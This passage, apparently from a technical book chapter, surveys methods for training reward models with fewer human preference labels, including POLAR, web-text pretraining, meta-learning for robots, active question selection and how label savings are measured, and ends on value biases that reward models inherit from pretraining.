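*WorldPM* still needs human votes. POLAR, the method introduced in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with labels that a program can assign automatically, based on whether the same language model wrote two texts.

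The reasoning starts from the penalty in the previous formula. When a policy trains on a reward $r$ with such a penalty, starting from $\pi_{\text{init}}$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

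With $\beta=1$, an answer that the target policy gives four times as often as the starting policy has a reward of $\log 4\approx 1.39$, plus a constant for that prompt. Each reward function thus corresponds to one target policy, so describing the target in effect describes the reward. Nobody can list an ideal policy's probabilities, but a developer can often get one good answer and treat it as a sample from that policy. POLAR's reward model therefore takes the prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and scores how likely the candidate is to have come from the same source as the reference.

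Pretraining works as follows:

1. The program takes the beginning of a text, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long. A small share of the prompts are instructions instead.
2. It picks two language models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 snapshots of one model at different stages of training.
3. The first model writes two continuations, $a$ and $a'$. The second writes one, $b$.
4. The reward model trains to score $a'$ above $b$ when $a$ is the reference, by minimizing

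$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a,a')-r(x,a,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

No step involves judging which text is better. If $a$ and $a'$ are rambling and $b$ is excellent, the correct choice is still $a'$. Some models in the pool got stuck repeating the same text. Dou and colleagues shortened these repetitions but kept enough to preserve the pattern, since it helps identify which model wrote a text.

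A second stage trains the reward model on the differences people care about. Annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer serves as the reference, and the reward model is trained to score the second-best above the worst. All three answers may come from the same model, so recognizing which model wrote an answer no longer helps.

The loss in the first stage falls predictably as the reward model grows. For models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, it followed

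$$L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A tenfold larger model has a loss about 9% lower, and halving the loss would take a model 12 million times as large. With training compute $C$, the fit was $L=2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%. Both formulas describe how well the network tells language models apart. They don't predict how well it will agree with people, and the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters had similar accuracy on human preferences.

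### What the reference contributes

In the accuracy test, the reward model was given the top-ranked answer to each question as a reference and had to score the second-ranked answer above the third. On science and technology questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR scored 81.0%. The best rival's reported score was 54.8%, but the detailed results show a rival scoring 60.7% when it was also given the reference. Over all questions, the smaller version of POLAR scored 74.0% and the larger of two Skywork reward models scored 72.4%, so the big gains must have come from categories with relatively few questions.

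Before training on the human rankings, the smaller POLAR model scored 66.3%. Using an OpenAI embedding model to measure each candidate's similarity to the reference scored 65.5%. On this test, pretraining the reward model to recognize writers, on nearly a trillion tokens, gave it hardly any advantage over a similarity measure until the human rankings set the criterion.

The benefit is clearer when the reward model trains a policy. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several versions of their reward model and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks:

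| Reward model | With 1.8 billion parameters | With 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, reference and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

All versions started from a pretrained language model and were trained on the same human rankings. POLAR's own pretraining added about 3 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. The reference added 1.9 and 1.0 points, respectively. The test doesn't show how many human rankings POLAR's pretraining replaces, because nobody repeated the test with fewer rankings.

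Other policies improved too. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with the larger POLAR, compared with 49.6 with a fine-tuned *WorldPM* model ten times the size. These gains required 1.25 million reference answers from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models, so the target policy was in effect a mixture of those four. The first policy scored only 56.4 when trained to imitate the same references directly, which is lower than its score with the reward model. For tasks that these four models do badly, the references would have to come from another source.

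One of the paper's examples shows how much the exact wording of the reference matters. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence that gives the answer, 3:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.69 |
| Same answer in other words | −1.34 |
| Spells out the word, counts correctly and answers 3 | −6.48 |
| Spells out the word, counts wrongly and still answers 3 | −9.29 |
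| Answers 2 in one sentence | −9.52 |

The order is sensible, but the right answer with its work shown scores 5.1 points below the right answer alone. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 99.4% chance that someone would prefer the short version, yet many people would like the explanation at least as much. In another example, the task is to summarize the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. An original and accurate joke scores −6.9, only slightly better than the −7.7 for a near copy of the reference that wrongly mentions dark wizards.

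POLAR also substitutes computing for some of the human labeling. Pretraining the larger version took 912 processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning on the human rankings took about 8. Dou and colleagues compare POLAR's 150,000 labeled examples with 40 million for the smaller Skywork model. But they also say that model was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, in which case POLAR used more labels.

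### Learning from how documents continue

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. ICM has a pretrained model label pairs of answers, whereas this method uses ordinary web pages, on the assumption that a document's real continuation is better than one taken from somewhere else.

The program cuts mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each serve as the prompt $p_i$ and the remaining 1,024 as the preferred answer $r_i$. The continuations of all other passages in the batch count as rejected answers. With $B$ passages in a batch and a score $s(p,r)$, the loss is

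$$\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big).$$

A batch of 32 passages gives 992 comparisons. The budget of 11 million tokens covers about 7,200 passages, which give about 220,000 comparisons in one pass.

A second term penalizes the square of every score, because the inflation seen in the coffee mug example produces extreme values on noisy data. Fan and colleagues tested this penalty by using the reward model to pick the best of several solutions to school math problems. The model's picks improved with the number of solutions when it was trained with the penalty, but without it they eventually became worse than random picks, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a solution whose score is far too high.

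On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, accuracy rose by up to 7.7 points on average, 16.1 on math and 5.4 on safety. The baseline is a language model with a random, untrained score layer. Five such baselines for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. After training, the model reached 36.2%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model reached 57.0%, but it was built on a model already tuned to follow instructions and started higher. The reported gains are the highest reached during training, and finding that peak requires a labeled test set.

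The average gain depended heavily on where the program cut the text. It fell from 7.7 points to 0.8 when the program cut only between sentences. Fan and colleagues explain that their method of keeping sentences whole produced batches of unrelated passages, whose continuations are easy to tell apart. When the program could cut anywhere, many passages in a batch came from the same document, so the network had to follow the argument closely to find the right continuation.

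The comparisons still never pair a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question. One training page contains a problem about the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot space diagonal, followed by the answer, 16 feet. The program compares the rest of that page with the rest of other pages, never with a version of the same page where the answer is 18 feet. If the page's author had made a mistake, the program would have marked the page with the mistake as preferred.

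Fan and colleagues then used the Qwen reward model to train two Llama models on two sets of math problems. As a control, they used the same Qwen network with its untrained score layer. These were the shares of problems solved:

| Source of the reward | 3B model, MATH | 3B model, GSM8K | 8B model, MATH | 8B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
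| Qwen, untrained score layer | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |

Web text beat the control in every column. But in the first column, the untrained score layer alone produced 13.1 points of the 15.2-point gain. A random combination of Qwen's features was apparently enough for most of that improvement, so a reward model can look effective in such a test without having learned what a good answer is.

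The Skywork models trained on 26 million curated pairs, so matching them on some measures without labels is notable. But doing without labels saves less money than the number of pairs suggests. Fan and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o write and judge all the answers in ten public preference datasets would cost about $5,700 for roughly 850,000 pairs, or less than a cent each. The main advantage of web text over machine labels is that it avoids the biases of a model acting as judge, although the reward model still picks up biases from the web pages and its base model.

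### Reward models that have practiced on other tasks

Robots have no equivalent of the web to pretrain on, but they may already have learned related tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) pretrains the reward model on comparisons from such earlier tasks. For example, a reward model for opening a door might be pretrained on comparisons from opening windows and drawers.

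Ordinary pretraining would look for one reward function that fits all the tasks, which is impossible when one task is to open a window and another is to close it. They use meta-learning instead, which looks for weights that adapt quickly. With $D_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$, $L$ for the usual loss and $\alpha$ for the size of a training step, it finds starting weights $\psi$ that minimize

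$$\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big).$$

The expression in parentheses is the set of weights after one training step on task $i$. The starting weights only need to let the network learn a good reward for opening or for closing from a few comparisons, and they don't have to be good at any task before that. Both tasks require the gripper to reach the handle first, so the network can learn that part in advance.

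For a new task, the agent learns as in PEBBLE but without the exploration phase. After each set of questions, the program resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again using every label so far. When Hejna and Sadigh continued training without this reset, the method still generally did better than PEBBLE, but worse than with the reset.

The reward model was pretrained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested on six others. For each test task, a scripted teacher supplied one-twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE's largest budgets. On five of the six, the agent eventually performed as well as one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. On three tasks, half as many labels were nearly enough for the pretrained model.

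The twentyfold saving does not count the labels for the ten earlier tasks. A program generated those labels from known reward functions, so someone had already written reward functions for those tasks, which preference learning is meant to avoid. If only trained policies are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labeling the behavior of task $i$'s policy as better at task $i$ than the behavior of any other policy. POLAR uses much the same idea for text. PEBBLE's budgets ran to tens of thousands of labels, so even with a twentyfold saving, the hardest tasks still need more labels than a person would want to give.

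For simpler tasks, real people could now do the labeling, with about a hundred answers or fewer. They struggled with the questions on which several reward models disagreed most, because the two clips often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and chose more pairs at random. The pretrained reward model also made the questions easier in the two robot-arm tasks, because it led the arm to move toward objects from the start, so the clips differed more visibly.

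With human labels and the pretrained reward model, the arm learned to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do at all. PEBBLE did make real progress on closing a door, where the easiest way is to slam the arm into it. The pretrained reward model gave higher reward to grasping the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh give as an example of pretraining that constrains the learned reward too much. Many people would also prefer using the handle, but the model's preference came from the ten earlier tasks, and nobody had expressed it for the door task.

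On a physical arm, the method brought the gripper to within about 6 centimeters of two targets, compared with 10 and 13 for PEBBLE. It pushed a block to within 19 and 6 centimeters of its goals, compared with 28 and 17 for PEBBLE. The policies had learned in simulation from scripted labels.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, adapt the policy to a new task instead of the reward model, and choose each question for the information they expect it to provide. If earlier training has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 equally likely tasks, ten well-chosen binary answers can identify the right one, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If one answer in ten is wrong, each provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and identifying the task takes at least 19 answers. Ren and colleagues design their questions to tolerate such errors.

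If the person wants something that isn't among the 1,000 tasks, their answers lead to whichever task fits them best, and after ten questions the agent may assign a high probability to that task even though it's wrong. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one on a task very unlike the earlier ones, though they didn't test this.

### Vision-language models as judges of robots

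A vision-language model's training data covers far more kinds of objects and activities than ten robot tasks do. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses such a model to give feedback in place of a person, while *RoboReward* uses one as the starting network for a reward model and trains it to grade robot videos from 1 to 5.

In both uses, a person only has to describe the new task in words, such as "put the mug in the sink", and doesn't have to compare clips of it. But people recorded most of the successful demonstrations that such models train on, and they checked *RoboReward*'s test videos. VOTP, which uses a pretrained video network, still needed five or ten preference labels for each task on a physical arm.

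General robot reward models also have trouble with behavior that their training videos lack, such as the failures that make up much of an agent's early training. Even with artificial failures added to its training videos, *RoboReward* has an average error of 0.845 on a five-point scale, which is large for an agent that has to learn from small improvements. If the hand moves from 10 to 5 centimeters from the mug, the grade may not change.

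A grade for progress also leaves out how the robot does the task. If one robot closes a drawer gently and another slams it, both can earn a 5 because the drawer ends up closed. Someone with a sleeping baby would prefer the gentle robot. They could add "quietly" to the instruction, but a model without audio has to infer the noise from the movement. Since the pretrained model can already distinguish success from failure fairly well, a few comparisons between successful clips would teach the reward model much more about this preference than further comparisons between success and failure.

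## How many labels are saved, and how that is measured

A claim that one method needs a tenth as many labels as another compares the two at equal performance. Write $n_A(p)$ for the number of labels with which method A reaches performance $p$, and $n_B(p)$ for the number method B needs. The label saving of B over A is

$$S(p)=\frac{n_A(p)}{n_B(p)}.$$

The result depends on the target $p$. In a test by Metcalf and colleagues, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button, using PEBBLE either alone or with REED, which learns the reward model's features by predicting the next state. These are points on the two learning curves, with success averaged over training and given as a share of what the true reward achieves:

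| Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

REED starts higher, but PEBBLE catches up and passes it. Joining the points of each curve with straight lines gives a different saving for each target:

| Target score | Labels PEBBLE needs | Labels REED needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 5,300 | 2,500 | 2.1 |
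| 0.55 | 6,900 | 5,000 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 16,700 | more than 20,000 | less than 1 |

Someone could use the same runs to report that REED halves the number of labels needed or that it saves none. On the walking task, REED scored 0.90 with 500 labels, while PEBBLE scored only 0.85 with 1,000. These results don't show how many labels PEBBLE would need to reach 0.90, so the saving at that score can't be calculated.

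The ratio is also unreliable where the curve of score against labels is flat. Doubling PEBBLE's labels from 10,000 to 20,000 raised its score on the button task by only 0.06. With ten runs and a standard deviation of about 0.26, chance can easily shift an average by 0.08, so an estimate of how many labels PEBBLE needs for a score in this range can be wrong by more than 10,000.

Researchers can avoid picking a convenient target by fixing it in advance. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the performance that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model reaches with all the data. Its method also learns from signs of how strongly people prefer one option, such as how fast they answer. On artificial data, it reached the target with 61% to 83% of the comparisons, so the ordinary model needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many. On real comparisons of text, it needed about 30% fewer pairs.

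In the real-data result, the saving also depends on whether one counts pairs or individual answers. The useful signal was agreement among four annotators who had all judged the same pair. A project that normally collects one answer per pair would pay for 1,000 answers to label 1,000 pairs, but for 2,800 answers to label 700 pairs four times each. Response times would have cost nothing extra, but they didn't help, possibly because the annotators also had to give reasons and other ratings for each pair.

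### Five methods on the same tasks

Papers in this field usually choose their own tasks and budgets, which makes their savings hard to compare. Metcalf and colleagues ran five methods side by side, with ten runs each and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Besides PEBBLE, REED and SURF, they included RUNE, which explores where several reward models disagree, and MRN (short for Meta-Reward-Net), which also uses the policy's performance to update the reward model. The published scores are:

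| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
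| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into place | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into place | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The REED column shows the contrastive version. Its Quadruped figure is 0.31, but the paper's detailed results give 0.83, which would raise REED's average to 0.69. If the REED and MRN figures in that row were swapped, correcting them would also lower MRN's average to 0.52.

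SURF's advantage over PEBBLE comes mostly from the small label budgets, where SURF averages 0.43 and PEBBLE 0.29. With the larger budgets, the averages are 0.66 and 0.62. On the cheetah task, ten times as many labels raised PEBBLE's score from 0.35 to 0.86 but barely changed SURF's, which went from 0.55 to 0.56. SURF keeps the same proportion of pseudo-labels in its training batches however many human labels it has, which may limit its performance when the human labels would be enough by themselves.

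Metcalf and colleagues were testing their own method, REED. They chose its learning rate and other settings separately for each task, but ran the other methods with the settings from the original papers, which may not suit these label budgets. Park and colleagues were also testing their own method, SURF, when they found that it did better than PEBBLE on all nine of their tasks. It is hard to say how much of either result comes from researchers testing their own method.

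### What mistakes cost in labels

The ranking also depends on the teacher. *B-Pref*, by Lee and colleagues, simulates teachers with different flaws. Some are undecided about close pairs, while others skip poor pairs, are short-sighted, choose partly at random or reverse 10% of their answers. Each differs from the perfect teacher in only one way, so the effect of each flaw can be measured separately, but a real person may well have several at once. The flaws can be large. The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the total weight.

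Metcalf and colleagues used these teachers too, except that their skipping teacher drops a random 10% of pairs. PEBBLE's scores were:

| Teacher | Walker, 1,000 labels | Quadruped, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Undecided | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| Skipping | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Short-sighted | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Mistaken | 0.76 | 0.55 |

These losses can be measured in labels. On the walker, 1,000 labels from the mistaken teacher were worth about 500 perfect ones, which scored 0.74. That is close to the limit, because an answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer. On Quadruped, 2,000 labels from the mistaken teacher were also worth only about 500 perfect ones, which scored 0.56, so training must have failed to use some of the information in the answers. Lee and colleagues tried label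 smoothing, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, but it didn't make the methods more robust to wrong labels.

The undecided teacher did better than the perfect one, and Lee and colleagues found the same on Quadruped. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when the two segments' total rewards differ only slightly, and the usual loss then keeps pushing the two predictions apart. A tie instead trains the reward model to value the two segments about equally. Letting people answer "equal" may therefore save labels with no drawback.

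Labeling mistakes can also reduce how many labels a better method saves. With perfect answers on Quadruped, 50 labels with REED worked about as well as nearly 1,000 without it. With the teacher that made mistakes, REED scored 0.49 with 50 labels, and PEBBLE matched that with 200. The true ratio could be quite different, because PEBBLE's score rose only from 0.40 to 0.55 between 50 and 2,000 labels.

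Metcalf and colleagues also averaged each of the five methods' scores over the perfect, mistaken, random and undecided teachers. REED scored 0.68, SURF 0.54, PEBBLE 0.53, MRN 0.50 and RUNE 0.46, so SURF's lead over PEBBLE shrank to 0.01. This average must cover more budgets than the table of five methods does, because PEBBLE averages only 0.45 over the same four teachers on the table's ten combinations of task and budget. The additional budgets are probably larger ones, where SURF had little advantage even with a perfect teacher. SURF's lead may therefore have shrunk because of these budgets rather than because pseudo-labels copied wrong answers into many other pairs.

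### Tests with real people

Scripted teachers and people can make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared human and scripted answers to the same questions and found that they often disagreed. In their maze, people noticed which way the robot was heading, but the scripted teacher didn't account for this because it only adds up the rewards at each step. On some easy tasks, such as locomotion, the older reward models did better with the scripted teacher than with people. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

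Scripted labels can also give worse results than human ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of Preference Transformer with a standard learning algorithm scored much lower with scripted labels than with human ones. Another such combination and the paper's own method scored similarly with both. Changing the source of the labels can therefore change the gap between two methods, and so the apparent saving in labels.

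Luu and colleagues tested VOTP, which labels clips by their similarity to judged ones, on seven datasets of recorded robot behavior, comparing scripted labels with human ones. For the robot-arm tasks, the human labels came from four people who don't work in robotics. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Two walking datasets account for the whole drop, and the score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the other five, the results barely changed or improved slightly.

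These tests show that methods developed on scripted answers can work with people. They don't measure how many labels the methods save when people do the labeling, because that would take at least one full learning curve with human labels, and each point on the curve requires a new round of labeling for every run.

### Labels missing from the count

Headline label counts usually include only the labels used to train the final reward model, but developers also need a way to choose the settings. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings separately in each environment. Developers who tune this way without a true reward to check each setting against have to hold back some labels for testing.

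Labels held back for validation or testing reduce the overall saving. In their robot-control experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues kept 1,000 of 5,000 comparisons for validation. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 250 labels that the model hasn't trained on. Suppose a new method trains on 50 labels instead of 500, and both methods need those 250 for testing. The totals are then 300 and 750, so the tenfold saving in training labels becomes a 2.5-fold saving overall. A count can also miss labels from earlier tasks, such as the ten tasks that Hejna and Sadigh used to pretrain their reward model.

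### Benchmarks that a wrong reward can pass

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment, and the reward model is used only to score those recordings. This is convenient for research on preferences because a person can label the clips once and every method can use the labels. But on many popular sets of recordings, the reward has little effect on the learned policy.

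Shin, Dragan and Brown noticed this when looking for tasks on which to test reward learning. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), they kept only the tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings, where a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, did not already produce a good policy. The later version, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), reports that on many offline benchmarks a constant reward works as well as the true one or better. A method could score highly on those tasks without learning anything from its labels.

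*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) explains why, and shows that even the negative of the true reward can give good policies. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, which means they treat anything missing from the recordings as bad because they can't try it out. If recordings of a hopping robot always stop when it falls, there is no data on what happens after a fall, so a pessimistic agent avoids falling whatever the reward. If the recordings mostly show good hopping, the agent also has little else to imitate.

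Researchers can check for this before they collect any labels. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares policies trained on the true reward with policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable if policies trained on the wrong rewards do well. This criticism applies less to Luu and colleagues' results on D4RL recordings. Their agents did much better there with correct labels for all the pairs than with ten labels alone, so the quality of the reward clearly mattered.

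PEBBLE, SURF and REED were mostly tested with agents that collect their own experience. These agents are much more sensitive to a wrong reward, so this flaw doesn't explain why the three methods need fewer labels.

### Asking better questions

Pseudo-labels and pretraining try to get more out of the answers a person has given. The main alternative is to choose more informative questions, which researchers call active learning. Its most striking result so far comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on preferences between its answers, in small batches:

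1. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 answers.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which of two answers the person would choose. The program asks about the pair on which these predictions vary most.
3. The program updates the reward model and the policy with the new choices, then moves on to the next batch.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

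With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched the standard procedure with 200,000. The standard procedure collects all its labels on answers from the starting policy before training the reward model and the new policy. The saving therefore comes partly from labeling the policy's latest answers, not only from choosing which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each.

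Instead of people, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, made the choices with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same model judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned its quirks would get credit for them. The standard procedure also needed comparisons that are easy to overlook. Asghari and colleagues saved about 20 versions of the policy it trained and kept the one that won most often on 1,000 test prompts. With people as judges, that would take about 20,000 further comparisons.

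The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, but this is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted both learning curves with the formula

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons won against the starting policy after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The saving then grows as a power of $n$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the standard one. The claim is that a million labels would match a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the standard procedure received in the experiment. A small error in either exponent would change the answer enormously.

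Researchers still disagree about which pairs are best to ask people about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for pairs that are nearly tied. They rank pairs by the uncertainty in the estimated reward gap minus the gap's size. If the gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another, the scores are −1 and 0.3. They would therefore choose the second pair, whose gap could be positive or negative. Many other methods would choose the first because its gap is more uncertain, even though its sign is already settled.

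They also prove that this can save many labels, using an example with $d$ unrelated comparisons, all easy except one with a small gap $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older approach needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels and theirs needs $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200.

The goal in this proof is to predict the winner of every pair, including pairs where the person hardly cares. Zhao and Jun leave open how much predicting every winner improves the model trained on the reward. People also find near-ties hardest to judge, and Hejna and Sadigh had to let people skip them because the clips looked identical. But on Quadruped in *B-Pref*, the agent learned better when the program chose uncertain pairs than when it chose pairs in other ways, even though the scripted teacher declared more ties.

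Choosing which comparisons to label also requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) estimates it over a small number of directions in which the network's weights can vary, instead of training several complete networks. The method needed the same number of labels as the alternatives or fewer, and ran much faster. The paper tests it on D4RL, so the accuracy of the learned rewards is better evidence for the method than the performance of the policies.

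### Whether the two kinds of saving add up

Choosing better questions can increase the information in each answer, up to a limit of one bit. If randomly chosen questions yield 0.1 bits on average, perfect selection reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of ten. Pretraining and pseudo-labels have no such limit, because they reduce the number of bits the person has to supply.

This suggests that the savings could multiply, and there is some evidence that they at least add up. In Metcalf and colleagues' comparison, every method selected for labeling the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, so REED improved on a baseline that already used one form of question selection. Asghari and colleagues started all their reward models from a pretrained language model, and their policies also trained on unlabeled answers. Their tenfold saving was therefore in addition to any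 saving from pretraining.

Two methods can save the same labels. Suppose the reward model could have correctly predicted the answers to 900 of 1,000 random questions. Pseudo-labels make those 900 answers unnecessary, and so does asking people only about uncertain pairs. Either method alone reduces the labels needed from 1,000 to 100, and using both still requires 100, not 10. A similar overlap may explain why Verma and Metcalf saw no meaningful further gain when they added SURF's pseudo-labels to Hindsight PRIOR.

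Metcalf and colleagues state that REED, SURF, RUNE and MRN are complementary and can be combined, but they didn't test a combination. A test would need learning curves for each method alone, for the combination and for plain PEBBLE, preferably with a teacher that makes mistakes.

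## How added assumptions enter the learned reward

Pretraining and pseudo-labels save labels, but the information they add may be wrong for the people in question, and a few labels may not be enough to correct it. Bayes' rule makes the trade exact. Write $R$ for a possible reward function and $D$ for a set of $n$ human labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Then

$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid R).$$

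The prior $P(R)$ is the probability of a reward function $R$ before anyone provides a label, and each label multiplies it by one more factor. The prior may still determine which reward function is most probable after five labels, but it usually makes little difference after 5,000.

The usual training loss for neural networks has the same structure, although the networks don't calculate these probabilities. The cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels, is the negative logarithm of the product above. Adding a penalty on large weights, as in the coffee mug example, has the same effect as a prior that favors small weights. The summed loss grows with the number of labels and the penalty doesn't, so the penalty counts about a hundred times as much relative to the loss with 50 labels as with 5,000.

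### How many labels it takes to overturn a prior

Suppose a reward model scores feedback on people's writing. Users want blunt criticism, but the pretrained network favors tactful criticism by odds of 20 to 1. When users compare a blunt comment with a tactful one, they choose the blunt one 70% of the time.

Such an answer multiplies the odds in favor of bluntness by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A mistaken answer divides them by the same number. On average, each relevant label therefore raises the logarithm of the odds by

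$$(0.7-0.3)\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.34.$$

The prior log-odds against bluntness are $\log 20\approx 3.0$, so it takes about 9 relevant labels on average to bring the odds to even, and about 9 more to make them 20 to 1 in favor of bluntness.

But most comparisons have nothing to do with tact. If only one in 100 does, it takes about 880 labels to reach even odds. If the labels were right 90% of the time, it would take about 170.

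The same prior saves 880 labels for users who like tact and requires 880 more for the others. If a reward function has a prior probability of zero, no number of labels can raise that probability. This happens when a reward model with fixed features has no feature for something a person cares about, such as the volume of the household robot's loudspeaker.

### Love and freedom

Real reward models inherit preferences of this kind. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. In an earlier study, two reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same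 developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a word list that psychologists had compiled and validated. It contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and had each reward model score the words as answers.

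When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. These differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were medium-sized, around 0.4 standard deviations.

The Llama models favor agency only in comparison with the Gemma models, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

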